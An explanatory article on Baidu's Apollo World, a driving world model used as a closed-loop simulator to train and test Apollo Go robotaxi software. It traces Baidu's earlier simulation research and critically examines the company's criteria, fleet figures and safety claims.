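# Apollo World: Baidu's world model for autonomous driving

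## The October 2026 report and what a driving world model is

Apollo World is a world model for autonomous driving, a learned system that predicts how the traffic around a car will change. The Chinese internet company Baidu uses it as a simulated city for training and testing the driving software of Apollo Go, its self-driving taxi (robotaxi) service, called Luobo Kuaipao in Chinese. Baidu presented Apollo World in Shenzhen on 3 November 2026.

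News of the project had come out six days earlier, on 28 October. The Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily reported that Baidu was developing a world model and would soon share its progress, according to TechNode's *Baidu reportedly developing world model as autonomous-driving ambitions expand* (2026). A Chinese version, Eastmoney's *百度将披露世界模型研发进展 或先用于自动驾驶* (2026), appeared the same morning, credited to the news agency Cailian Press. The headline gave driving as a possible first use, but the article said the model's purpose was unclear, as was any connection with Apollo Go. The reporter wrote that the model could improve prediction and decision-making in complicated scenes if Baidu applied it to driving. Baidu had not commented. Robots were a plausible alternative, since Baidu already served more than 50 organisations in embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body), including the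 robot maker Unitree.

At the Shenzhen event, Baidu presented Apollo World as a simulator to train and test the car's software. Sia (2026), in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*, reported that Baidu was already using the model to test and validate Apollo Go's software, with robots as a possible later application. The October story in STAR Market Daily had instead suggested a predictor that helps a car decide what to do. A world model can do either, but a predictor should be judged by whether it improves decisions on the road, and a simulator by whether its results match what happens there.

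### Predicting the next state

The term "world model" has become loose. Companies now apply it to video generators and to 3D environments that a user can wander through, as well as to models that predict the effects of actions, as Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) points out. The narrower meaning fits in one expression:

p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) behind a van, and a model works in steps of a tenth of a second. The driving software applies the brakes.

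- sₜ is the state of the world at moment t: where the car, the van and a nearby cyclist are, how fast each is moving, what colour the traffic light is. Some models hold the state as a list of such numbers. Others hold it as camera images, or as the cloud of points that a lidar returns when it measures distances with laser pulses.
- s₁, …, sₜ is the run of states up to now. The history matters because one still image does not reveal whether the van is slowing down, while several in a row do.
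- aₜ is the action at moment t, here braking at 4 metres per second squared.
- sₜ₊₁ is the state a tenth of a second later. The car has advanced 1.48 metres and its speed is down to 14.6 metres per second.
- p( … | … ) is the probability of each possible next state, given everything to the right of the bar. The car's own motion is nearly certain. The van driver's is not, and neither is that of whoever is following behind, so the model has to spread its prediction over several outcomes.

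Only the latest action appears in the expression because the effects of earlier braking and steering already show in the states.

Predicting a tenth of a second ahead is of little use by itself, so the model treats its prediction as the new present and predicts again. A ten-minute taxi ride takes 6,000 predictions at this rate. Because each prediction depends on the ones before it, a small early mistake, such as a cyclist who starts drifting a few centimetres too far left at every step, can grow until the scene no longer resembles traffic.

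At the Shenzhen event, Baidu set out two requirements for a world model, causality and interactivity. In Sia's summary, causality means that the model predicts what comes next from past information and the current state (s₁, …, sₜ in the expression). Interactivity means that actions (aₜ) influence the states that follow. Baidu chose these criteria for its own product launch, so it can be expected to meet them, but they match the ordinary definition of a world model and exclude many systems. For example, a program that produces a flawless video of a Shenzhen junction fails the interactivity requirement if braking doesn't change what happens next in the video.

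### Inside the car and outside it

A world model that runs inside the car helps choose the next action. The car's computer generates a few candidate actions, uses the model to predict what would follow each one, and scores the predicted outcomes.

Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van, and the model estimates a 10 per cent chance that she will swing out around it into the car's path. If the car holds its speed, half of those cases end in a collision, so the overall risk is 5 per cent. Easing off cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent. Hard braking removes it, but jolts the passenger and creates some risk of being hit from behind. Engineers assign penalties to these outcomes, say 1,000 for a collision, 1 for easing off and 5 for hard braking. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for holding speed, 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2 for easing off and 5 for hard braking, so the car eases off.

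The choice depends on the accuracy of the 10 per cent estimate. If the model had put the chance of a swerve at 0.1 per cent, holding speed would have come out at 0.5 and easing off at about 1, and the car would have carried on towards the cyclist. A prediction error inside the car becomes a driving error within moments, and the onboard computer has to finish the whole calculation before the situation changes.

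The October report suggested this use. According to TechNode's summary, forecasts of surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and road conditions could improve a car's planning and decision-making.

When a driving world model runs outside the car, it simulates the road. The driving software picks an action, the model computes what the world looks like afterwards, and the software receives that as its next input. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) describes Apollo World as working this way, with simulated cars and pedestrians that react to the vehicle and simulated camera and lidar data that go back to the driving software. No passenger depends on any single prediction, but errors still do harm later and less visibly, through software that learned from an inaccurate simulation or passed a test it should have failed.

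Accounts of the launch differ slightly on whether Baidu trains its software in Apollo World or only tests it there. Sia mentions current use in testing and validation. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Baidu already uses it to train the Apollo Go fleet. *百度Apollo首次披露Apollo World世界模型，已在萝卜快跑测试中投入使用* (2026), from the finance site JRJ, describes Apollo World as a virtual environment for both training and testing the driving software, which Baidu calls AI Driver. The difference matters because training changes the software to do better in the simulator, whereas testing leaves it unchanged. If simulated drivers always give way slightly too readily, software trained among them can learn to push in, and a test in the same simulator will then reward that habit.

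### Modular and end-to-end driving

Apollo Go operates at Level 4, meaning its vehicles need no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. Wang Liang, chief architect of Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group, told the Shenzhen audience that the industry had still not reached real scale. According to Gasgoo, he attributed this to an "impossible triangle" of absolute safety, a human-like driving style and coverage of every kind of city and road. He put much of the blame on how engineers have built driving systems for the past decade.

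That approach is modular. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module picks a path around them. Wang objects that errors compound from module to module and that the modules rely on handwritten rules. In the example of the cyclist and the parked van, perception might place the cyclist half a metre too far to the right. Prediction then has her passing the van without swerving, so planning receives a forecast of a clear path and maintains the car's speed. The car is still heading for the cyclist, even though prediction and planning both worked correctly on the data they received.

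An end-to-end driving system is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving actions. It doesn't first reduce the scene to a fixed list of objects, so image details that a perception module would have discarded, such as a cyclist's glance over her shoulder, can still affect the steering. It also does away with most hand-written rules.

Wang's case for the new design should be weighed against its drawbacks. In a modular system, an engineer can open the list of objects after a near miss and see that the system had misplaced the cyclist. An end-to-end system may offer no such list, and its behaviour in a new situation is harder to predict from its behaviour in old ones. Wang seems to accept this, since in Lucia's report he presents virtual testing as a way to catch problems before the less predictable end-to-end models are deployed at scale.

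The change of design also requires more of a simulator. Engineers can test a modular planner by giving it a made-up list of objects and their positions. An end-to-end system takes in camera images and lidar points, so the simulator has to supply both and keep them consistent with each other as the car moves.

It is unclear how far Baidu's end-to-end software has driven. JRJ reports that it has covered more than a million kilometres fully driverless, while Apollo Go's fully driverless total, across all software, is above 240 million kilometres. The end-to-end figure could be much higher than a million, but if it is close to that, the system accounts for less than half of one per cent of the fleet's driverless distance. Software of another design would then have driven the rest, which would be weak evidence about the system Baidu now wants to deploy more widely.

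### Replay and closed-loop simulation

Road tests can supply the missing evidence only slowly, and they cannot supply some of it at all. Wang showed cases that included a quarrelling couple who lie down in the car's blind spot and a child who runs into the road. He said the software has about a thirtieth of a second to decide. Nobody can schedule such events on a public street or repeat them for the next version of the software.

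Engineers have therefore used simulation for well over a decade, mostly replay. A car with sensors records a real drive, and engineers then run new software on the recording. Replay is cheap, and it is enough for some purposes. For example, an engineer needs only the recorded images to check whether a new version detects a pedestrian the old one missed.

A replay test loses its meaning when the new software drives differently from the recording. Gasgoo cites Wang's example of an update that makes the car change lanes one second earlier. On a real road, nearby drivers would adjust, but in the replay they follow their recorded paths.

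Here is an invented example of how far it can mislead. The test car travels at a steady 15 metres per second, and another car is approaching from behind in the next lane at 20. In the recorded drive, the test car moves into that lane at second six, when the other car is 12 metres behind. The other driver brakes immediately, slows to 15 metres per second over two seconds, and ends up 7 metres behind.

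Suppose new software moves over at second five, when the gap is 17 metres. A real driver who braked in the same way would end up 12 metres behind. The replayed car does not brake until second six, as in the recording, and ends up 7 metres behind. If the software moves over at second seven instead, the error is reversed. A real driver would have no reason to brake until then and would end up 2 metres behind, but the replayed car still starts to brake at second six, before the lane change.

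| Test car moves over at | Smallest gap in replay | Smallest gap if the other driver reacts |
|---|---|---|
| second 5 | 7 m | 12 m |
| second 6, as recorded | 7 m | 7 m |
| second 7 | 7 m | 2 m |

Replay gives all three versions the same result, which is too harsh for the early lane change and leaves out a near miss in the late one.

The state in the expression for a world model can be divided into x, the test car, and y, all other road users. The fault in replay is that yₜ₊₁ comes from the recording, whatever action aₜ the test car takes. In a closed-loop simulation, yₜ₊₁ depends on aₜ because the other road users respond to the test car, and their response determines what it senses next. This is Baidu's interactivity requirement. A closed loop also requires new sensor data, because the recorded images show the street from the original car's position. If the test car changes lanes a second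 earlier than the original car did, the recorded images no longer match its position.

A closed-loop simulator's result for a lane change can be no better than its model of the driver behind. The right-hand column of the table assumes a driver who brakes the instant the test car moves, but real people take time to notice. If the driver in the bottom row brakes one second later, their car closes the remaining 7 metres and hits the test car, where the simulation had shown a gap of 2 metres. Replay at least contains the behaviour of real people, though they were responding to a different manoeuvre.

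### Apollo Go in late 2026

Baidu models such drivers using data from its Apollo Go fleet. According to Sia, Baidu argues that virtual validation is useful only as far as it reflects real conditions, and that Apollo Go's driving data connects the two. The data also helps Baidu choose the scenes most worth testing.

At the launch, Baidu said its fleet covered 28 cities and had completed more than 23 million rides. It had driven more than 350 million kilometres autonomously, over 240 million of them without a safety driver (a person in the car who can take over from the software). Baidu published its third-quarter results within two weeks, on 16 November. *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), a summary of those results, gives 30 cities as of October and more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of that month. For comparison, Baidu (2025) gives the results for the same quarter a year earlier.

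| Source and date | Cities | Autonomous km | Fully driverless km | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, third-quarter results, 2025 | 22 | 240 million | 140 million | – |
| Sia, launch figures, 3 November 2026 | 28 | over 350 million | over 240 million | over 23 million |
| Yang, third-quarter results, 16 November 2026 | 30 | over 390 million | – | – |

The launch figures seem to have been out of date when Baidu presented them. The totals of 3 and 16 November differ by about 40 million kilometres, but the fleet drove only about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the whole third quarter. Unless "over 350 million" was very loosely rounded, it is the fleet's total from the summer.

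Of the roughly 110 million kilometres that Baidu added between the 2025 results and the launch figures, about 100 million were fully driverless. This is consistent with Lucia's report that Apollo Go's operations in mainland China now run entirely without safety drivers. The fleet added about 150 million kilometres in a year, an average of 37 or 38 million a quarter, and slightly less than that in the latest quarter, so growth in distance has not sped up. Baidu describes the fleet's safety record as excellent, but Yang's summary gives no crash count.

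Baidu's 2025 list of mainland cities includes Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Chengdu and Chongqing. Fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. In Dubai, where Apollo Go sells fully driverless rides, Baidu doubled its fleet that quarter and widened the service area. In Abu Dhabi, it had received permits for fully driverless commercial service by late 2025. In London, Baidu is still testing on open roads with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, and in Hong Kong its cars run driverless tests on the airport island. Lucia also lists Switzerland and South Korea among the places where Baidu is testing or expanding.

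ChinaTechNews.com calls Apollo Go the largest robotaxi operator in China, ahead of rivals such as WeRide and Pony.ai, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the country could have a million robotaxis by 2035. Many Chinese operators limit their spending abroad by having local partners own and run the cars. They cannot pass on the cost of developing the software in the same way, and each new city adds to it because, according to Gasgoo, the software must be validated again there. Recordings from mainland China are of limited help with that. Traffic in Shenzhen, for example, drives on the right, so replaying it would not reproduce the left-hand traffic of London or Hong Kong.

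## Baidu's simulation research before Apollo World

In replay, traffic does not react to the test car, and the cameras cannot leave the recorded route. Baidu's researchers were working on both problems by 2019. *AADS* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2019), by a team from Baidu Research and several universities, described a system that puts simulated traffic into photographs of real streets.

The usual alternative was a simulator built like a video game, such as the open-source CARLA. Artists had to model its streets by hand, traffic mostly followed scripts, and the pictures still looked artificial. Software trained on such pictures did worse on real ones.

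### Real streets with simulated traffic

Baidu recorded streets by driving an SUV through them at about 30 km/h. The SUV carried laser scanners, a lidar and a pair of cameras on its roof, and took a photograph roughly every metre. Baidu released 143,906 frames in which every pixel has a label such as car or tricycle. It also recorded 1,000 kilometres of paths taken by cars, cyclists and pedestrians in Beijing.

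AADS first erases the recorded traffic and fills the holes with plausible background. When the test car leaves the recorded route, the system takes the four nearest photographs, uses the laser data to work out how far away everything in them is, and warps each one to the new viewpoint. It then combines them by taking each pixel from one of the four, because blending them left obvious flaws.

The system adds simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians to the photographed scene. Each is a traffic agent that picks its own velocity at every frame from recorded velocities, favouring those that avoid collisions and keep its motion smooth. The system estimates the light in the photograph so that added cars cast matching shadows. To simulate lidar, it calculates where each laser beam would hit the scene, using angles and noise that the team measured on real sensors. The true beam angles were usually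 1 to 3 degrees off the ideal ones.

In the earlier lane-change example, then, the driver behind could brake when the test car moves over, and the cameras could follow the car into the next lane. The evidence that the agents behave like real drivers is weak. On a simulated four-lane road, the distributions of their speeds and closest distances matched the recorded data more closely than an earlier method's did. But both distributions could match even if the simulated drivers reacted to a lane change a second too early.

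Most of the experiments tested AADS as a source of training data. In the largest, the team trained a network to pick out individual objects in lidar scans and scored it out of 100:

| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated | 91.0 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 83.0 |
| 16,000 real | 93.3 | 75.8 | 62.6 | 86.3 |
| 100,000 simulated, 1,600 real | 94.1 | 75.3 | 61.4 | 86.4 |
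| 100,000 real | 94.4 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 88.5 |
| 100,000 simulated, 32,000 real | 94.9 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 88.9 |

After training on simulated scans, the network needed only 1,600 real ones to match the overall score it reached with 16,000 real scans alone, which saves a great deal of hand labelling. The mixture did better on cars but slightly worse on pedestrians and cyclists, who are most at risk in a collision. With simulated scans alone, the network scored lower than with the same number of real ones, by about 3 points for cars, 8 for pedestrians and 10 for cyclists.

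The results for camera images are harder to interpret. A detector trained on 1,600 of Baidu's real photographs was better at finding vehicles in another collection of street photographs than one trained on 1,600 CARLA images. Adding 800 AADS images to the real photographs improved detection by roughly 1 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that their images may be closer to reality than a game engine's. But the addition also made the training set 50 per cent larger, which could itself explain the improvement. They report no detector trained on AADS images alone, or on the real photographs plus 800 CARLA images. The same objection applies to their test of predicting where road users will go next, in which errors fell sharply, most of all for cars, when they added 20,000 simulated frames to 20,000 real ones.

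These experiments concern perception and prediction. They don't show that driving software that does well on a street simulated in AADS also does well on the real street. Picture quality also dropped as the test car moved away from the recorded route. AADS could only show a street recorded in sunshine as sunny, and it could only simulate streets that had been scanned.

### One overhead map for two sensors

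Later work at Baidu replaced the edited photographs with a model that generates the whole scene. *BEVWorld* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024), by a team entirely from Baidu, describes a world model that predicts camera images and lidar points together. BEV stands for bird's-eye view and refers to the overhead map of the surroundings in which the model holds its state.

The model first compresses the lidar and camera data into a map of the space around the car. It divides that space into vertical columns and sorts the lidar points into them. For each column, it takes four points at different heights, finds where they appear in the camera images, and retrieves the visual information there. It then combines the two sources and compresses the result until each cell of the map holds four numbers, which are learned codes with no fixed meaning such as "car" or "kerb".

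A diffusion model then predicts future maps. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data, which lets them generate new data from pure noise. This one takes the current map, two earlier ones, and the car's speed and steering, and turns noise into six future maps covering three seconds. It generates all six at once, whereas an autoregressive model would build each map on the one before, so errors could grow as in the example of the drifting cyclist.

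Finally, the model turns each predicted map back into sensor data. It expands the flat map into a three-dimensional grid and sends imaginary rays through it, one for each lidar beam or for each point of a coarse camera image. It samples 150 points along each ray. At point i, which lies at distance tᵢ, the grid yields an opacity αᵢ between 0 (empty air) and 1 (solid). The weight of that point is

wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

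so a point counts for little if something opaque stands in front of it. The lidar distance is the sum of all wᵢtᵢ. For the camera, the model uses the same kind of weights to add up visual features, and another network turns these into a full picture.

Suppose a ray passes through empty air and reaches the back of a van, with opacity 0.9 at 20 metres and 1 at 21 metres. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and everything behind the van gets zero. The lidar distance is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 21 = 20.1 metres, and a camera pixel in that direction takes its appearance from the same two points. If the model predicts the van will be two metres closer, the lidar distance decreases and the van looks larger in the camera image.

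This is why a shared map keeps the sensors consistent. Two separate generators could put the van at 20 metres in the lidar data and at 25 in the image, and software that fuses both sensors would then receive contradictory data that no real street produces. The shared map can still be wrong. If it puts the van in the wrong lane, both the lidar data and the image will show it there. The map also doesn't guarantee fine detail, because the network that completes the picture enlarges the visual features eightfold and has to fill in anything smaller.

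Zhang and colleagues tested the design by compressing sensor data and reconstructing it, without any forecasting. They measured lidar error by Chamfer distance, which depends on how far each point lies from the nearest point in the other cloud. The error was 2.67 with camera images alone, 0.19 with lidar alone and 0.15 with both. Rays mattered even more for the images, which the team scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a comparison of the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and FID was 5.5 with rays and 67.3 when a network had to learn the geometry by itself.

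The researchers used two datasets for forecasting. The first, nuScenes, is a public collection of real 20-second drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They trained on 700 drives and tested on 150. The second was three million frames they collected from the CARLA simulator, across eight virtual towns and 14 kinds of weather.

| Test data | FID after 1 s | FID after 3 s | Lidar error after 1 s | Lidar error after 3 s |
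|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 22.9 | 37.4 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| CARLA | 36.8 | 43.1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

On real drives, BEVWorld's lidar error grew by two thirds between the first second and the third, and its pictures also got worse. Copilot4D, a rival lidar model, had a lower error of 0.58 at three seconds, but it used six past frames instead of three and a guidance technique that doubles the computation. Without the guidance, its error was 1.40. BEVWorld's Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video equivalent of FID, was 154, against 212.5 for the best earlier model that also used no hand-labelled scenes. With labels, that model reached 122.7.

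Three seconds is long enough to show a car braking, but a ten-minute taxi ride is 200 times as long. To simulate the whole ride, BEVWorld would have to generate it in three-second stretches, each built on the last, and errors could still accumulate. It is also uncertain how accurately BEVWorld responds to the car's actions. The paper shows pictures of the car turning left, turning right, speeding up and slowing down on command, but doesn't measure whether the motion matched the command.

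The compression step was also useful outside simulation. When the team used it as the starting point for a network that detects objects and predicts their paths, the average error of the best of five predicted paths fell from 1.43 to 0.97 metres. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 survey, lists a later model, OmniGen, that also generates camera and lidar data from one shared overhead map. Apollo World also has to keep two sensors consistent, but Baidu's launch description in Sia's report, "agent-driven, multimodal", does not link it to BEVWorld.

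### The driving software of 2024

On 15 May 2024, two months before BEVWorld appeared, Baidu presented a large model called the Autonomous Driving Foundation Model (ADFM) in Wuhan. ADFM is driving software, not a simulator. Baidu Apollo's product page *Apollo Automotive Robot* credits it with fast perception from cameras and lidar, more natural paths learned from human driving, and a better understanding of city streets through a model that relates images to language.

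Yicai Global's *Baidu's Apollo Launches World's First Foundation Model Supporting L4 Autonomous Driving* (2024) quotes Baidu's head of intelligent driving, Wang Yunpeng, as saying that ADFM allowed driverless service to start in a new city within six months. Gabriella's *Baidu Apollo launches Apollo ADFM large model, sixth-gen unmanned Robotaxi* (2024) reports that Baidu also said the model was more than ten times safer than human drivers, and that its cars had covered over 100 million kilometres by April without a major accident.

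That distance cannot support the safety claim. The cars drove it before the launch, probably using earlier software for much of it. It is also only about 62 million miles, and in 2019 Li and colleagues cited an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a reduction in deaths and injuries. The result also depends on which accidents Baidu counts as major.

On 4 December 2024, Baidu extended ADFM to outside developers through version 10.0 of its Apollo Open Platform, which provides ready-made self-driving software (Gabriella, *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development*). According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, the additions include learned decision-making and path generation, overhead-view perception, a network that estimates which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and more than 150 safety monitoring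 items. The software could run Level 4 driving on a single Nvidia Orin vehicle chip.

Apollo 10.0 still had separate modules for perception, localisation, and planning and control. Machine learning had improved this modular design but not replaced it, and Wang Liang would criticise the design in Shenzhen two years later. Because the planner was a separate module, engineers could still test it without the generated images that end-to-end software needs.

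### Following a path on video

Baidu's next model, *DriVerse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), generates such images as video, from one front-camera photograph and a planned path. Its developers, also all at Baidu, started from a general video generator, which had learned mostly from scenes with little camera motion and did not follow coordinates well.

DriVerse gives the generator the car's path in two forms. A text prompt describes each stretch of the path as one of twelve clock directions. The system also places virtual fixed points around the car and draws coloured trails showing how each would move across the picture as the car advances. A further training step penalises changes in a moving object's appearance from frame to frame.

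The generator produces eight seconds of video in one pass and makes longer videos by continuing from a finished frame, normally the last. After a sharp turn, that frame may show almost nothing of the original street. So if fewer than 60 per cent of the fixed points remain in view at some moment, the system continues from that moment instead.

Li and colleagues measured how closely the video followed the path by reconstructing the camera's route from the generated frames and comparing it with the intended route. They tested DriVerse against Vista, then the leading public driving model, using recordings published by the American robotaxi company Waymo.

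| Test | DriVerse, path error | Vista, path error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1.68 m | – |
| 15 seconds | 2.10 m | 3.72 m |
| 30 seconds | 2.74 m | – |
| 15 seconds, turns over 40° | 4.65 m | 8.48 m |

This improves on BEVWorld's pictures of turning left and right, but the errors are still large for a driving test. On sharp turns, the error exceeds the width of a city lane, which is about three metres. A route reconstructed from a single camera also has no absolute scale, so the team rescaled it to fit the intended route before comparing the two. This makes the measure lenient. A video of a car driving straight at 10 metres per second would score zero error even if the path specified 15. The measure therefore cannot show whether the car reaches a crossing at the right moment.

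It also does not cover other road users. When the team left out the training step for moving objects, vehicles at junctions reversed or swerved abruptly, but the path error rose only from 1.68 to 1.73 metres. The full model produced more plausible traffic, but the paper includes no test of whether a driver behind would brake for a car changing lanes.

Longer videos were also worse. On nuScenes, FVD rose from 95.2 at eight seconds to 143.5 at 15 seconds. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to errors that accumulate once the model continues from its own output. Vista scored 158.0 at 15 seconds. *World Models*, a 2026 survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, lists compounding errors as a persistent challenge.

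DriVerse dropped lidar and all but one camera. *UniFuture* (2025), which shares several researchers with BEVWorld and DriVerse, recovers some of the geometry by predicting the distance to each part of the scene along with the image. It reached an FID of 11.8, against 15.5 for Vista. A retrained Vista scored 23.4 in the DriVerse experiments on nuScenes, so comparing FID scores across papers is unreliable.

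Li and colleagues had not yet connected DriVerse to a simulator or used it to train driving software. Other researchers have since run world models in a closed loop with driving software. *HelloWorld* (2026) couples a generative world model with Alpamayo 1.5, an open-source driving model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese electronics and car maker, reports 45-second videos from seven cameras and closed-loop tests of Xiaomi's own driving software. It came out in November 2026, the same month Baidu presented Apollo World.

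In closed-loop simulation, the driving model and the world model both gradually drift from the recorded drive, according to *HelloWorld*. The driving model drifts because it acts on generated images, and the world model drifts because it builds on its own earlier output. For example, if the world model draws a cyclist too far left, the driving model steers right, and the next images have to show a manoeuvre that no real driver made. DriVerse could avoid this problem because its path was fixed in advance.

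## Apollo World: how the simulated city works

Baidu's case for Apollo World starts from Wang Liang's "impossible triangle" of safety, human-like driving and coverage of varied cities. A car that stops whenever someone stands near the kerb will rarely hit a pedestrian, but it gives its passengers a jerky ride and irritates the drivers behind. A car tuned to one city's fast traffic may drive too aggressively for the next. Baidu also has to prove the car's safety again in each new city, among drivers the software has not encountered before.

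Testing driving software on the road is slow. Yang Ze, who leads Baidu's world model team, said each version needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average. According to Gasgoo, Baidu releases a version to passengers only if it completes that distance with a safety driver and without a dangerous situation. The Chinese AI news site Synced points out in *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026) that a car can cover hundreds of thousands of kilometres without meeting the interaction its developers want to test. That article is enthusiastic about Baidu, but it has the most detail on how Apollo World works.

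End-to-end software made validation even harder. An engineer quoted in KrASIA's *What exactly is a "world model" in smart driving?* said that with modular systems "you could test each part separately", which kept validation costs low. With an end-to-end system, engineers have to let the whole car drive and watch what happens.

Engineers still have to trade a smooth ride against a safe one, but with a simulator they can see how much of one they have given up for the other before a new version reaches the road.

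### The "2+3" criteria

Baidu has two requirements for a world model, causality and interactivity, and three measures of its quality. The definitions below follow Eastmoney's *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026), and the examples are from Synced.

| Criterion | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The model predicts the next moment from the past and the current state, and does not piece the past together afterwards | The model can work out what braking leads to |
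| Interactivity | Actions from outside change the states that follow | Speeding up changes what nearby cars do |
| Physical accuracy | Simulated states follow the laws of the real world, and skills learned in simulation still work there | Braking distances are longer in rain |
| Persistence | The world runs for a long time without objects or details drifting | The street stays coherent from one junction to the next |
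| Real-time speed | Delay is low and does not grow with the complexity of the world | Changes keep up with the driving |

Causality here refers only to order in time, so a model can satisfy it and still confuse cause and effect. In recordings of real traffic, for example, a robotaxi often brakes just before the car ahead does, because both are approaching a red light. A model could learn from this that the car ahead tends to brake when the robotaxi does. If new driving software then braked for no reason, the simulated car ahead would brake too, making the software's mistake look like good driving.

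Interactivity is also an easy requirement to meet, since traffic that reacts in the wrong way still counts as interactive. Safety therefore depends mostly on physical accuracy, which includes whether skills learned in simulation work on the road. Baidu doesn't count physical accuracy among the requirements, which makes sense because a poor world model is still a world model. But Wang wants Apollo World to do more than meet those requirements. In Lucia's report, he called it "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety", as opposed to a painter that generates videos. If its physics is inaccurate, unsafe cars will pass its tests.

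Real-time speed matters mostly for cost. A simulator can pause simulated time while it computes the next frame, so a slow one may give the same result later and at greater expense. Tests that include the car's own computer are an exception, because engineers can only check whether that computer meets Wang's limit of a thirtieth of a second if the simulation runs in real time.

None of the published definitions includes a threshold, such as the number of minutes a street must stay coherent or the largest acceptable delay, so two companies with simulators of very different quality could both claim to meet all five criteria.

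### One cycle of the loop

According to Synced, the AI Driver sends steering, throttle and braking signals to Apollo World at each step, and the simulator returns camera images and lidar points for the resulting scene. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) adds that the system can produce this sensor data in real time.

Baidu has not published equations, but a loop of this kind has three parts:

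oₜ = g(sₜ)

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

- oₜ is the sensor data at moment t, and g is the part of the simulator that produces it from the state sₜ.
- π is the AI Driver, which turns the sensor data up to now into the action aₜ.
- The last line is the world model from earlier. The sign ~ means that the simulator draws the next state at random, with likelier states coming up more often.

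The AI Driver has to find the pedestrian in the images and lidar points, as it would on the road, because it never receives the state itself. The test therefore also covers perception mistakes. The simulator draws the next state at random, so the same test can end differently on a second run. Engineers would have to repeat it many times to learn how often the software fails.

In an invented example, the robotaxi is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. A pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead. The simulator works in steps of a tenth of a second.

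In the first cycle, the images show the pedestrian with one foot on the road, and the lidar points place her 20 metres away. The AI Driver returns straight steering, no throttle and enough braking to slow the car at 4 metres per second squared. The world model moves the robotaxi forward by 0.98 metres and lowers its speed to 9.6 metres per second. The driver behind has not noticed anything yet. The simulator then generates images in which the pedestrian is slightly larger and lidar points that place her 19.02 metres away.

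The AI Driver keeps braking. After the second cycle, the distance is 18.08 metres and the speed is 9.2 metres per second. After ten cycles, the driver behind reacts and brakes equally hard. The pedestrian sees the robotaxi slowing down and walks on, but she would have stepped back if it had kept its speed.

| Time | Robotaxi's speed | Distance to the pedestrian's path | Gap to the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
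| 0 s | 10 m/s | 20.0 m | 15.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s | 15.5 m | 14.5 m |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s | 12.0 m | 13.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s | 9.5 m | 11.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 2 m/s | 8.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 2.5 s | 0 m/s | 7.5 m | 7.0 m |
| 3.5 s | 0 m/s | 7.5 m | 5.0 m |

The robotaxi comes to rest after 25 cycles, and the car behind stops a second later.

### Generating the future frame by frame

Synced describes the underlying model as a causal autoregressive multimodal model. "Multimodal" means that it generates both camera and lidar data. "Causal" has the same narrow meaning as in Baidu's criteria, so each frame depends only on what came before it. For three steps, the probability of a whole sequence is

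p(s₂, s₃, s₄ | s₁, a₁, a₂, a₃) = p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, a₂) × p(s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃, a₃)

The simulator can compute the first factor as soon as it has a₁. It then shows the AI Driver the result, receives a₂ and computes the second factor.

Many video generators instead produce a fixed-length clip all at once. *Epona* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such models' difficulty with long videos and flexible lengths to this approach. It also causes a problem in a closed loop, because the car's later actions, a₂ and a₃, haven't been chosen when the clip begins. BEVWorld, Baidu's 2024 model, predicted three seconds at once. A simulator built on it would have to either fix the car's actions for three seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres, or discard most of each prediction and start again.

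Working frame by frame also prevents an autoregressive model from adjusting an early frame to fit a later one, as a generator that produces the whole clip can. The driving software has already received the early frame. To try to get some of the benefit of both approaches, Xiaomi first trains its driving model on sequences in both directions, so that it can learn from later frames as well as earlier ones, and then adapts it to use only past frames. Baidu has not described its own training method.

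The images and lidar points also have to agree at every step. In answer to a question from TechNode, Wang said the model fuses the two, and Yang said combining them gives the system more information than vision alone. Neither explained whether Apollo World keeps one shared map of the scene, as BEVWorld did, or aligns two separate outputs.

### Traffic that decides for itself

Every simulated road user in Apollo World is a traffic agent with its own goals. *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界*, a promotional column by Wei Shuai (2026), lists cyclists as well as cars and pedestrians. In one of Synced's examples, the robotaxi can either take a ramp onto an elevated road or stay on the street below. The car beside it can merge if the robotaxi takes the ramp, but may stop and wait if the robotaxi stays below.

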